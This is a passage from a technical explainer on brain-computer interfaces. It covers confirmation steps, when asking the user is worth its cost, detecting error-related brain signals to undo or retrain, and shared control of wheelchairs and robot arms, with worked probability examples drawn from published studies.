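With confirmation, three healthy people completed 15 tasks each, and one of them completed five more. No task failed because of a decoding error. Tasks took 1.83 attempts on average, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the failed attempts to users choosing the wrong skill or position. Confirmation can't prevent these mistakes, because the decoder has correctly identified what the user chose.

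Confirmation turns decoding errors into delays. At 42.2% accuracy, a user needs an average of 2.4 attempts to get the intended skill, so five seconds of recording becomes about 12. Selecting the object takes another 12 seconds on average. In one cooking task, the two choices together took 45.7 seconds, including the time to decide and confirm.

A whole task took 20 minutes on average. The user spent about 80% of this time deciding and producing brain signals, which the researchers attribute partly to the confirmation step. They accept that the system is too slow for anything urgent.

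The successor saves time mainly through faster and more accurate decoding. *NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three tasks with one healthy user. The improved decoding alone cut the average task time by 44% compared with the first system, and the time spent deciding and decoding by 60%. The new system also includes a model that works with both images and text and, after one demonstration of a task, proposes the next object and skill. Its proposals were right 83% of the time, but they raised the savings only slightly, to 46% and 65%. Pouring tea took longer with the proposals, 12.6 minutes instead of 8.9, though one user's results can't show why.

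### When asking is worth the trouble

A designer has to decide whether the device should act at once, do nothing or ask the user to confirm. Suppose a decoder detects a command to send an email, and the probability that the user meant it is 0.8. Sending the email is worth 1 if the user meant it and -10 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.1 for the time and effort it takes, and the device then sends the email only if the user says yes.

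Let *p* be the probability that the user meant the command, *a* the chance that the device reads a "yes" when they did, and *b* the chance that it reads a "yes" when they didn't. With a gain *G*, a loss *L* and a cost of asking *k*, the value of asking is

*V* = *paG* − (1 − *p*)*bL* − *k*

The options compare as follows:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 | −1.2 |
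| Do nothing | | 0 |
| Ask; the answer is always right | 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Ask; the answer is wrong 10% of the time | 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Ask; half of unmeant commands get a "yes" | 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 | −0.38 |

With a decoder that is right 80% of the time, acting at once is the worst option because a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good. Asking first is much better, even when one answer in ten is wrong. In the last row, however, asking is worse than doing nothing. With these numbers, it is better only if fewer than 31% of unmeant commands get a "yes".

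Whether the device should ask also depends on the decoder's confidence. If 10% of answers to the confirmation question are wrong, asking is the best option when *p* is between about 58% and 98%. Below that range, the device should do nothing. Above it, the device should act without asking, because the question would be a greater burden than the mistakes it prevents.

This lower limit matters for a device that is always on. In the earlier example of a user who gives 20 commands an hour, only 35% of the device's activations were intended. If the device asked for confirmation at every activation, it would interrupt the user about 55 times an hour, including 36 times when the user had not intended a command. A confirmation step therefore can't replace a decoder that recognises the idle state.

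The size of the loss matters just as much. If an unmeant action loses only 1 instead of 10, acting at once and asking (with 10% wrong answers) are both worth 0.6. This fits how Harrell treats his sentences. A wrong word in a chat with a friend does little harm, so he often lets it pass, but Peracha and colleagues note that a user may want every word right in a report.

### Why the second signal should come from somewhere else

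The last two rows of the table differ only in how often an unintended command gets a "yes". This rate tends to be high when the second reading repeats the first one's mistake.

If the device confirmed a command by running the same decoder again on the same second of brain activity, it would get the same result, so the check would add nothing. Asking the user for a new attempt a few seconds later is better because the random noise will have changed. But if the decoder reacted to a television programme or had drifted since its last calibration, the cause of the mistake may still be present.

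Before the question, the odds that the user meant the command are 4 to 1. A "yes" multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*. If *b* is 0.1, this is a factor of 9, and the probability rises to 97%. If *b* is 0.5, the factor is only 1.8, and the probability rises to 88%. Since a loss is ten times as large as a gain, acting is better than doing nothing only above 91%. The device therefore shouldn't send the email when *b* is 0.5, even though the user has apparently said yes.

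Harrell's gaze and the robot users' jaw muscles are useful for confirmation because they don't depend on the brain signals that the decoder interprets. A burst of noise in the speech cortex won't move his eyes to a button. Harrell's system also uses his gaze to prevent stray clicks. He can control his own computer's cursor through the implant, and the software pauses that cursor whenever he looks at the implant's screen.

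Using a separate sensor for confirmation doesn't guarantee that its errors are independent of errors in the brain signal. A drowsy user may produce a misleading brain signal and also rest their eyes on the wrong button. If a robot's proposals are nearly always right, the user may also get into the habit of confirming them without looking, including the wrong ones.

What the device does when it gets no answer also matters. Harrell has to select a button before the computer speaks. Zhang and colleagues describe a clenched jaw as a negative response, which suggests that the robot goes ahead unless the user objects. Going ahead by default saves effort when most choices are right, but someone who has fallen asleep or looked away can't object.

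### Fatigue and urgent messages

The calculation gives every question the same penalty, 0.1, but a question that is easy to answer once may be exhausting the hundredth time. Harrell produces about 410 sentences, or 4,400 words, on a day of use. Rating a sentence takes him a second or less of steady looking, so checking every sentence takes up to seven minutes a day. At a second each, checking every word would take more than an hour.

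Card and colleagues found that the brain signal tended to be weaker when Harrell seemed tired, and that decoding tended to be worse when the signal was weaker, though they did not measure fatigue systematically. A tired user therefore needs the check more, but has less energy for it and may give less reliable answers.

Delay can also make a correct action less valuable. If the email in the example loses half its value while the device waits for an answer, the value of asking, with 10% of answers wrong, falls from 0.42 to 0.06. For a call for help, doing nothing may also be harmful, so the value of doing nothing would be below 0.

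Harrell can turn the rating step off, and told the researchers that he does so three or four times a week, either because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He estimated that this affects fewer than 1% of his sentences. Skipping the check makes sense when a delay would do more harm than a wrong word, but an emergency is also when a fluent but wrong sentence could mislead a caregiver most seriously.

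### Users without a reliable second signal

Both systems depend on muscles that paralysis can eventually affect. A reviewer of the study of Harrell's implant pointed out that eye control often fails in late-stage ALS. The researchers replied that Harrell could operate the whole interface with the cursor he controls through the implant.

That would keep the check available, but it would no longer be fully separate from the speech decoder, because the cursor uses the same electrodes. A loose connection or a general change in the signal could affect both. Harrell moves the cursor with a different kind of mental effort from speaking, which should prevent some shared mistakes. Nobody has tested this over a long period, because he almost always used his gaze to operate the interface.

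Researchers have proposed other signals for people with very little movement. *Novel BCI paradigm for ALS patients* (2023) describes an interface that detects the change in pupil size when a person shifts focus between near and far. The user makes a selection by shifting focus twice, which the designers expect to take less than five seconds, and then confirms it in a second menu. At first the user would both choose and confirm with the pupil. After learning to control the EEG by imagining movements, the user could make some of the choices that way.

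An unreliable movement can still be useful if the software treats it as evidence instead of a final decision. *RSVP Keyboard with inquiry preview* tests this with an EEG keyboard for people who retain some movement. The software combines switch presses with the EEG and a language model's predictions, so an accidental press can shift the probabilities but doesn't determine the result by itself. The study included 24 people without disabilities and one with incomplete locked-in syndrome, who was almost completely paralysed. Performance varied widely, and some participants preferred the keyboard without the switch.

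If the user has no second signal, a designer can require a pattern that rarely occurs by chance, as the Utrecht team did for night-time calls, though this makes the command slow and tiring. The designer can also limit the device to actions that are easy to reverse, and have it detect the brain's response to a mistake and undo the action.

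## Detecting the brain's response to a mistake and undoing the action

A user can correct a mistake with another brain command, such as a backspace, but the decoder may misread that command too. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* adds that systems based on imagined movement can usually distinguish only a few mental tasks. Reserving one for corrections leaves fewer for other commands, and adding another task makes the decoder less accurate. An automatic undo relies on brain activity that the user doesn't have to produce on purpose. Unlike a confirmation step, it requires no extra action from the user when the device carries out the right command.

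### What an error-related signal looks like

An error-related signal is brain activity that follows when a person notices a mistake. In the EEG it typically has a short negative peak, a short positive peak and a longer negative tail. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, recorded it from people watching a robot reach for the wrong object. The negative peak came about 250 milliseconds after the robot's arm began to move, and the signal was strongest at the centre of the head. People produce it without training, and it can follow other people's mistakes as well as their own.

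The response has a clear shape in an average of many trials, but a device has to recognise it in a single noisy one. It helps that the software has a record of when the device acted, so it only needs to examine the second or so that follows, whereas a command can come at any moment.

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues trained their classifier on 50 trials per person, in which they knew whether the robot had chosen correctly. They took 800 milliseconds of EEG from the start of each movement and kept nine electrodes near the centre of the head. For each electrode, they averaged the trials with wrong choices to make one template and the trials with right choices to make another. They then compared each new trial *x* with both:

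*d* = *r*(*x*, wrong) − *r*(*x*, right)

Here *r* is the correlation, which is 1 for an identical shape and around 0 for an unrelated one. If a trial correlates 0.4 with the "wrong" template and 0.1 with the "right" one, *d* is 0.3, which suggests an error. The classifier computed one score from the nine values of *d* and 190 other numbers that described how the signals at different electrodes varied together.

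A threshold on this score decided whether the robot changed course. Let *c* be the share of errors the detector catches and *w* the share of correct actions it wrongly flags. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised

cost = √(0.7(1 − *c*)² + 0.3*w*²)

They gave missed errors more weight than false alarms because a robot's uncorrected mistake could injure someone.

### A robot that switched targets

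In the live experiment, a light showed the observer which of two objects was correct. The robot, a two-armed model called Baxter, picked the correct one 70% of the time. It first moved its arm sideways to reveal its choice. If the classifier detected an error-related signal, the robot switched to the other object. Otherwise, it carried on. Five people took part, and the researchers excluded one who had meditated during the task.

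Because there were only two objects, the robot ended up at the correct one whenever the classifier was right. When Salazar-Gomez and colleagues later trained and tested the classifier on all the data from these sessions, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. Without any correction, the robot would have been right 70% of the time. Part of the shortfall arose because the researchers chose a threshold that caught more errors but also caused more false alarms. The live classifier had less training data and did worse. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes its performance as around chance level.

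A second signal was easier to detect. It occurred when the robot made the right choice, the software wrongly switched that choice, and the observer saw the robot act against their judgement. This signal was about twice as large as the first and varied less from person to person. In the later analysis, a classifier recognised these cases with 87% accuracy, compared with 58% by chance. The researchers didn't use this signal in live control.

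### When an undo does more harm than good

The robot's results illustrate a general problem, which is that a detector can be better than chance and still make a device worse. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct actions, and the device undoes everything it flags. The outcome depends on how many errors the decoder makes in the first place:

| Per 100 actions | Decoder makes 10 errors | Decoder makes 2 errors |
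|---|---|---|
| Errors undone | 8 | 1.6 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 0.4 |
| Correct actions wrongly undone | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Total mistakes afterwards | 6.5 | 5.3 |

Undoing flagged actions lowers the number of mistakes per 100 actions from 10 to 6.5 with the weaker decoder, but raises it from 2 to 5.3 with the better one. The better decoder makes few errors to catch, and the detector can flag any of its 98 correct actions by accident.

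If *e* is the decoder's error rate, undoing reduces the number of mistakes only when it removes more errors than correct actions:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

This is the same as *e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*). For the detector in the example, the break-even point is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9 errors per 100 actions.

The calculation gives equal weight to wrongly undoing an action and leaving an error uncorrected, which is reasonable for typing. Fixing a wrong letter takes two selections, one to delete it and one to type the right letter. The user saves one selection if the device deletes the wrong letter automatically, and has to make one extra if it deletes a correct letter. For a call for help, cancelling a real call would be much worse than letting a mistaken one through, so the break-even error rate would be higher.

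The software could reduce the damage by checking for the observer's second response after every undo and restoring the action if it found one. If it again caught 80% of wrongful undos and misjudged 5% of the rest, the 6.5 mistakes would fall to about 3.3. With the better decoder, the 5.3 would fall to about 1.5, fewer than the 2 it made without any correction. However, the user would see some correct actions disappear and come back, and a distraction that caused the first false alarm could also interfere with the second reading.

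### Typing errors in monkeys

Detectors that use implanted electrodes are much more accurate. In *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors* (2017), Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues had two monkeys move a cursor with their brain activity and select squares on a grid by holding the cursor over them. The task was hard enough that the monkeys chose the wrong square about 20% of the time.

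The researchers looked for an error signal in the motor areas already used to control the cursor. In the first recordings, they delayed the reward and the sound until 600 milliseconds after each selection, so that the brain's response to these wouldn't be confused with its response to the mistake. By 400 milliseconds after the selection, a classifier could distinguish correct from incorrect selections with 97% accuracy in one monkey and 94% in the other. Its accuracy was already about 84% at the moment of selection, presumably because the monkeys could see the cursor resting on the wrong square.

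Further tests with one monkey supported this interpretation. Rewarding every trial or removing the sound did not change the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell by five percentage points, to 92%, when the correct square no longer changed colour as the cursor reached it. Even-Chen and colleagues could not entirely rule out that the classifier was detecting the monkey's intention to move the cursor somewhere else, but this would hardly matter for undoing an action.

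The researchers tested two kinds of correction in real time. One deleted the selection if the classifier detected an error 400 milliseconds afterwards. The other acted just before the selection and made the monkey hold the cursor in place for another 50 milliseconds, which gave the monkey time to move it away. A false alarm with the second method added a delay of only 50 milliseconds, whereas after a wrongful deletion the monkey had to select the square again.

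The researchers measured performance by the bit rate, which credits each correct selection with *b* bits of information and subtracts the same amount for each wrong one:

bit rate = *b*(*s* − *f*) / *T*

where *s* is the number of correct selections, *f* the number of wrong ones and *T* the total time. Deletion raised it by 20% in one monkey and 32% in the other, and the longer hold raised it by 24% and 23%. With a better cursor decoder, which they tested in one monkey, the longer hold still added 8% on a grid of 36 squares and 18% on a grid of 49.

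The figures for deletion are somewhat generous. The researchers added a 400-millisecond pause after each selection in both conditions, on the grounds that a person typing would often stop to think anyway. If a user would otherwise move straight to the next key, waiting for the classifier takes time from every selection. With deletion and a wait of *d* per selection, the bit rate becomes

*b*[*s*(1 − *w*) − *f*(1 − *c*)] / (*T* + (*s* + *f*)*d*)

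Without the wait, deletion raises the bit rate under exactly the condition derived above. With a detector that was right 97% of the time about both correct and wrong selections, deletion would break even when 3% of selections were wrong. The wait raises that break-even point. Even-Chen and colleagues estimated that deletion could more than double the bit rate when 35% of selections were wrong, but could lower it when only 5% were.

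### From monkeys to people

The same group then looked for the signal in two people with implants in the hand area of the motor cortex, who had used a cursor to select squares and to type. *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues, 2018) reports that a classifier caught 70% to 85% of errors and wrongly flagged 0% to 3% of correct selections. With the worst of these figures, 70% and 3%, automatic undo would break even when about 4% of selections are errors. But the researchers ran the classifier on recordings, so the participants never had a selection undone, rightly or wrongly.

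A related signal exists in the part of the motor cortex that speech implants use. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports that this signal can be used to identify a speech implant's mistakes with up to 86% accuracy. If that accuracy were the same for correct and wrong words, automatically deleting flagged words would remove more correct words than wrong ones whenever the implant's error rate was below 14%. Harrell's implant has a far lower error rate than that. However, nearly half of his sentences at home need some correction, and a detector could usefully highlight doubtful sentences for him to check.

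*Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* describes a live system in epilepsy patients that used activity in the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, to correct the interface's mistakes. This reduced the need for users to intervene. The system relied on half a second of data from about a second after the error began, which is probably too late for steering a cursor.

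*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest live test for continuous control. Three men with spinal cord injuries steered a cursor to targets by imagining movements. A second classifier examined the same motor cortex activity in 80-millisecond windows and estimated the probability that the cursor was moving away from the target. When the probability exceeded 0.85, the software cut the cursor's speed by 70%. The software didn't reverse the movement, so a false alarm only slowed the cursor briefly, and the user could still see and correct its course.

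The benefit depended on how well each man could already control the cursor:

| Participant | Control without the slowdown | Significant improvements with it |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | Completed about 37% of trials | More trials completed, more targets reached per second, easier to use |
| P2 | Usually succeeded, but with a wandering cursor | All six measures, including straighter paths |
| P4 | Completed nearly all trials | Smaller deviations from the ideal path, easier to use |

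A classifier trained on this task also helped with other tasks without retraining. P2 did better at picking up a target and dragging it back. P4 was faster at a video-game task in which he had to hold a cup still under an ice dispenser. Holding still is hard with many decoders because small movements continue when the user wants none.

A slower cursor is easier to control whatever the reason for slowing it, but its average speed often didn't change significantly. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the first set of trials in each session always ran without the slowdown. The men weren't told which version they were using, but they could see that the cursor behaved differently.

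It is less certain that the classifier detected the men noticing an error. The researchers labelled its training data as error whenever the cursor was getting further from the target, and also for the 200 milliseconds before each wrong turn. Brain activity in those 200 milliseconds resembled the activity during the error, which Gontier and colleagues take as a sign that the men saw the mistake coming. But it also contained less information about where they wanted to go. The classifier may therefore have detected a poor steering signal that caused the wrong turn, in which case it could work even when the user hadn't noticed anything.

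### Errors that an undo can't fix

Most of these systems intervene after the device has acted, so the action must be reversible. A device can delete a letter or move an arm back, but it can't take back a spoken sentence or return a spilled drink to its cup. Designers can make some actions reversible by delaying their effects, such as by holding an email for a few seconds before sending it.

This method also depends on the user noticing the mistake. That is a serious weakness for a device that is always on, because many false activations happen when the user isn't paying attention. Harrell, for example, could not have reacted to the nonsense his implant produced while he was asleep. Missed commands are also hard to detect this way, since nothing happens on the screen and the software has no event after which to look for a response. People may be able to learn to notice small errors. Neuroscience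 News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors* (2026) describes an experiment in which live feedback on part of the error-related signal made people more aware of small errors in steering a cursor.

Even a correctly detected error signal doesn't show what was wrong. According to the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, people produce error-related potentials after their own mistakes as well as a machine's, and researchers have also looked for them when people judge a robot arm's actions by personal criteria. Suppose a user tells a robot to put a cup on the table and an error-related signal follows. The decoder may have misread the command, or the user may have chosen the wrong place or changed their mind as the arm moved. The place may also be right, but the user dislikes how close the arm came to a vase. The signal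 could also be unrelated to the robot, for example if the user saw someone make a mistake on television at that moment.

Putting the cup back makes sense after a misread command, a wrong choice or a change of mind, but it is the wrong response in the cases of the vase and the football match.

### Retraining the decoder on error signals

A device that undoes a mistake may still repeat it later. *Errare machinale est*, a review of the field, describes using error-related signals to recalibrate the decoder to make the mistake less likely. Even-Chen and colleagues suggest that a decoder could adjust itself more strongly after an error. From their recordings, they could also tell which of four directions the correct square lay in, with 68% accuracy in one monkey and 76% in the other. A device might therefore learn both that it was wrong and what it should have done.

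The cause of an error matters much more for retraining the decoder than for undoing an action. If a user sends a message and instantly regrets it, the device can rightly cancel it, even though the decoder read the command correctly. But labeling the brain activity that produced the command as "don't send" would teach the decoder to ignore real commands.

False alarms have the same effect, and they make up a larger share of the flagged actions as the decoder improves. In the worked example, when the decoder makes 10 errors per 100 actions, the detector flags 12.5 actions, of which 4.5 (36%) were correct. When the decoder makes 2 errors, the detector flags 6.5 actions, of which 75% were correct. A decoder that relabelled every flagged action as a mistake could improve at first and then start to unlearn correct responses.

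Learning by trial and error can tolerate more noise, because it averages over many attempts. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. In a simple version, the reward for an action might be

*R* = *R*₀ − *λp*

where *R*₀ is the reward from the task itself, *p* is the detected probability of an error and *λ* sets how much the brain signal counts. If the detector in the example gives only yes or no answers and *λ* is 1, a wrong action loses 0.8 on average and a correct one 0.05. The software should still come to prefer the correct action, even though some individual penalties are undeserved.

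*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) tested this approach with a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. Adding the output of EEG classifiers to the reward made the arm learn faster than rewarding success alone. With some weightings of the brain signal, its final success rate was also higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues against reducing the signal to a yes or no, since this discards the classifier's uncertainty. Using the probability of an error instead makes the penalty smaller when the detection is doubtful.

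Averaging helps only if false alarms are equally likely for every action. If a correct but sudden movement startles the user every time, the software will learn to avoid that movement, and more data will reinforce this.

A more cautious option is to leave flagged actions out of the training data instead of relabelling them. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* lists removing erroneous trials among the established uses of error signals. A false alarm would remove one good example from the training data but wouldn't add a wrong label. For the few actions that would change the decoder most, the device could ask the user what went wrong, much as Harrell's system learns only from sentences he has approved.

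## Wheelchairs and robot arms that read commands in context

Undoing a wrong command is too late once a wheelchair has hit a wall, so it would be better to reject the command before the chair moves. The brain signal may be too weak to show which commands are wrong, but a wheelchair or robot arm can also carry a camera or a laser scanner. If the decoder outputs "right" and there is a wall on the right, the decoder has probably made a mistake. Using the surroundings to check commands is a form of shared autonomy, in which the user's decoded signal and the machine's control software together determine the action.

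### A wheelchair with a laser scanner

Vanacker, Millán and colleagues (2007), in *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, built a filter of this kind for a wheelchair steered by EEG. Twice a second, the decoder gave probabilities for three commands: forward, left and right. A laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in every direction ahead of the chair, and the software looked for openings wide enough to drive through. It turned these into a second set of probabilities. With openings ahead and to the left and a wall on the right, forward and left each got 0.5 and right got 0. For each command *C*, the software then calculated

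*P*(*C*) = *P*_EEG(*C*) × *P*_env(*C*)

and carried out the command with the highest result.

Suppose the decoder wrongly gives "right" a probability of 0.8, "forward" 0.15 and "left" 0.05. The products are 0, 0.075 and 0.025, so the chair goes forward. If the software averaged the two sets of probabilities instead, "right" would score 0.4 and "forward" 0.325, and the chair would turn towards the wall. The researchers chose multiplication because their decoder sometimes gave the wrong command a very high probability.

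Two able-bodied beginners drove a simulated wheelchair over five days. They said their intended direction aloud so that the researchers could check each steering decision, and the researchers switched the filter on and off between sessions without telling them. The filter raised the share of correct decisions by 7.25% for one driver and 7.70% for the other, and their average speed by 18% and 23%. From the second day, the drivers also had to reach a goal. The first driver got there within four minutes in these shares of sessions:

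| Day | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 86% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% |

The percentages are consistent with about ten sessions a day, so the reversal on day 5 could be chance. But Vanacker and colleagues found the same pattern in the individual steering decisions. The filter helped when the decoder performed poorly and could do harm when the decoder performed well, much as an automatic undo does.

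Part of the harm came from the assumption in *P*_env that the driver always wants to move smoothly forward. One driver had learned to turn around in a corridor after ending up facing the wrong way. With the filter on, the software discarded many of the driver's intended turning commands as probable errors.

The filter also assigned no probability to the driver intending no command. Steering took deep concentration, so drivers rested by calling out "stop", which paused the decoder. The chair then continued along its path while a separate program kept it away from the walls. The test never required the system to recognise the idle state from brain activity, and a driver who couldn't speak would need another way to rest.

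### Help with the last few centimetres of a grasp

In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) limited the software's help to the area around each object. Two people with paralysed arms and legs steered a robot arm through implanted electrodes. A camera system identified the objects on the table, and the software had a list of hand positions that would grip each one securely. Around each position it defined a cone 25 centimetres long. Outside the cone, the user alone steered the hand. Once the hand entered it, the software inferred that the user wanted to grasp the object and began to mix its own steering commands with theirs.

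The machine's share of the command was

*α* = 1 / (1 + exp(11.6*D* − 6.9))

where *D* is 1 at the far end of the cone and 0 at the grasping position. This gives the machine about 1% of the command at the edge, 75% halfway in and 99.9% at the object. If, halfway in, the user's command would move the hand away at 10 centimetres a second and the machine's would move it closer at the same speed, the hand would still move closer, at 5 centimetres a second. Overriding the machine is therefore easiest near the edge. One participant did manage to steer away after the software had picked the wrong object.

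The users also decided when to close the hand. The software ignored any attempt to close it before it was in position, and afterwards filtered out brief signals to let go, so that a stray signal wouldn't make the hand drop the object.

| Task | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube onto a box, participant 1 | 22% | 78% |
| Moving a cube onto a box, participant 2 | 0% | 46% |
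| Lifting the right one of two cubes, participant 2 | 46% | 92% |

The two-cube task is the better test of whether the arm did what the user wanted, because the researchers told the participant which cube to lift but didn't give the software that information. He lifted the wrong cube in one of 24 assisted attempts.

In every trial, though, the participants were trying to pick something up. At home, a user might reach past a cup for a light switch, or want to push the cup aside. Either way, the hand would enter the cone and the software would treat the movement as the start of a grasp. Downey and colleagues suggest letting users switch the assistance off, partly so they can push objects.

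### Eating with two robot arms

The machine had a much larger role in *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* (Handelman, Osborn and colleagues, 2022). A man with a spinal cord injury and implants on both sides of his brain used two robot arms, one holding a fork and the other a knife, to cut and eat a pastry. Positioning and turning both hands takes 12 separate controls. He controlled at most four at a time by attempting hand gestures, and the machine set the rest.

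| Stage | What the user decided | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When to begin | Waited for him to move the right hand forward |
| Fork | Which part of the pastry to spear | Brought the fork over the food |
| Knife | Where to cut, and so the size of the piece | Brought the knife over the food |
| Cut | How to move the knife down and the fork away | Set the remaining positions and angles |
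| Bite | How to move the food into his mouth | Brought it to a point in front of his face |

The software moved to the next stage when he seemed to have finished the current one. It smoothed the decoder's output so that a brief false gesture didn't count as a command. Once he had given a sustained command, the software ended the stage if 1.1 seconds passed without another. A pause that long therefore moved him to the next stage even if he was still considering where to cut. With badly chosen settings, some stages ended before the knife or fork was where he wanted it.

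The decoder identified his gestures with 64% accuracy for the left hand and 68% for the right, compared with 20% by chance. He cut off a reasonable piece and brought it to his face in seven of 37 attempts. In seven others the food fell off the fork, and in 11 the fork never touched the food. Most of the attempts served to calibrate the system, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable a finished version would be. The researchers had given the robot the order of the steps and the approximate positions of the plate, the food and his mouth. The system could interpret weak signals because it had this detailed plan, and it would be useless for a task without one.

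### Inferring the goal and blending the commands

In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa describe shared control as two steps. The machine predicts what the user is trying to do, then combines its own command with the user's.

The prediction can use Bayes' rule. The software starts with a prior probability for each possible goal *g*, perhaps based on what the user usually wants. It then updates this with each of the user's inputs *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on:

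*P*(*g* | *u*₁, …, *u*ₜ) ∝ *P*(*g*) × *P*(*u*₁ | *g*) × … × *P*(*u*ₜ | *g*)

The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) estimate how likely an input is for a given goal by comparing the user's path so far with the most efficient path to that goal. If the path would be a long detour on the way to the cup, the cup is probably not the goal.

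The command that reaches the motors is then

*u* = (1 − *α*)·*u*_user + *α*·*u*_machine

where *α* runs from 0, for full manual control, to 1, for full autonomy, and usually grows with the machine's confidence in its prediction. Downey and colleagues used the hand's closeness to the object as the measure of confidence. The machine's command can come from a planned path or, in an AI copilot, from a trained model.

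A machine that waits until it is confident about one goal gives no help while several are still likely. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid this by choosing the action *a* with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

expected cost of *a* = Σ *P*(*g*) × (cost of reaching *g* after *a*)

Suppose a cup stands 40 centimetres in front of the robot hand and 10 to the left, and a bag of chips stands 40 in front and 10 to the right. Moving 30 centimetres forward shortens the distance to both from 41 centimetres to 14, so the robot can safely do that before it knows which one the user wants. Javdani and colleagues also added a penalty for departing from the user's command.

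Their method counts only the user's inputs as evidence, not the robot's movements. Otherwise, a robot that drifted towards the cup on a weak guess would count its own drift as evidence that the user wanted the cup, and would become more confident as it moved closer. The method still assumes that users steer as if they had no help. Aronson and Short (2024) found that people notice changes in the assistance and adapt their control strategy to it, so a user's inputs may partly reflect what they expect the machine to do.

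Context also can't replace a signal that carries almost no information. In *Vision-aided brain–machine interface training system for robotic arm control* (2019), Kim, Nam and colleagues used EEG to estimate which direction two people with spinal cord injuries wanted to move a robot arm. The software then steered the arm towards the target closest to that direction. With this blended control, the participants touched the correct target less than half the time, which was worse than chance.

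### A cup and a bag of chips

Prior probabilities make common requests faster and rare ones slower. Suppose the user wants the cup 70% of the time and the chips 30% of the time. Each decoder sample points to one of them and is right 60% of the time, or odds of 3 to 2. The arm starts moving when the probability of one goal reaches 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

The odds start at 7 to 3 for the cup, and each sample that points to the cup multiplies them by 1.5. After *n* more samples for the cup than for the chips, the odds are (7/3) × 1.5ⁿ, which first exceeds 9 when *n* is 4. The chips start at 3 to 7, so they need a lead of 8 samples:

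| Lead for the true goal | Probability if the user wants the cup | Probability if the user wants the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 49% |
| 4 | 92% | 68% |
| 6 | 96% | 83% |
| 8 | 98% | 92% |

Because four samples in ten point the wrong way, the arm takes an average of about 18 samples to set off when the user wants the cup, which needs a lead of 4, and 29 when the user wants the chips, which need a lead of 8. The arm also goes for the wrong item more often when the user wants the chips (19% of the time) than when the user wants the cup (3%), because random errors can easily produce a lead of 4 for the cup before the chips reach a lead of 8.

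Over many requests in these proportions, the arm would still make the right choice 92% of the time. Reporting only this average would hide how often the machine overruled the less common wish. The driver who wanted to turn around in the corridor had a more extreme version of this problem, because the filter gave that wish a very low prior probability.

A wrong guess matters less if the user can keep steering, as the participants in the grasping study could. The system in *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does not allow this. It reads a short stretch of motor cortex activity once, and a trained model then uses cameras to complete the grasp. In tests with old recordings from monkeys, a simulated robot arm completed the grasp in 81% of 132 new scenes. But Li, Lee and colleagues point out that the robot can pursue a wrong target for the whole attempt while carrying out every movement smoothly.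 In another task, the system also worked with activity from before the signal to move, when the animal might still have been able to cancel the movement.

### When the user wants neither

The calculation has so far assumed that the user wants either the cup or the chips. Suppose instead that the user is watching television and wants neither, and that each sample is equally likely to point to either one. The lead then wanders up and down at random until it happens to reach 4 for the cup or 8 for the chips, and the arm sets off. This takes 4 × 8 = 32 samples on average, or about three seconds if the decoder produces ten a second. Requiring more confidence delays the false activation but doesn't prevent it:

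| Confidence required | Lead needed for the cup | Lead needed for the chips | Average time until noise moves the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 8 | 3 seconds |
| 99% | 10 | 14 | 14 seconds |
| 99.9% | 15 | 20 | 30 seconds |

The cause is the same as for the decoder trained only on left and right, which had no way to output "neither".

The remedy is to add "no goal" to the list. Suppose "no goal" has a prior probability of 90%, the cup 7% and the chips 3%. Four samples in a row favouring the cup now raise its probability to only 14%, instead of 92%. For the arm to move, the odds that the user wants anything must rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. Pure noise produces evidence that strong in at most one idle period in 81, however long the period lasts.

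But the user now has to wait much longer for the cup. With a decoder this weak, reaching 90% would take roughly 240 samples, or 24 seconds, because a run in which 60% of samples point to the cup looks much like noise. The safeguard also depends on idle activity being evenly balanced. If something on television makes more than about 55% of the samples point to the cup, the evidence for the cup will build up again. And after an hour of idleness, the software would assign "no goal" such a high probability that a real command could hardly change the result. The software therefore has to limit or reset that probability, which lets some false activations back in.

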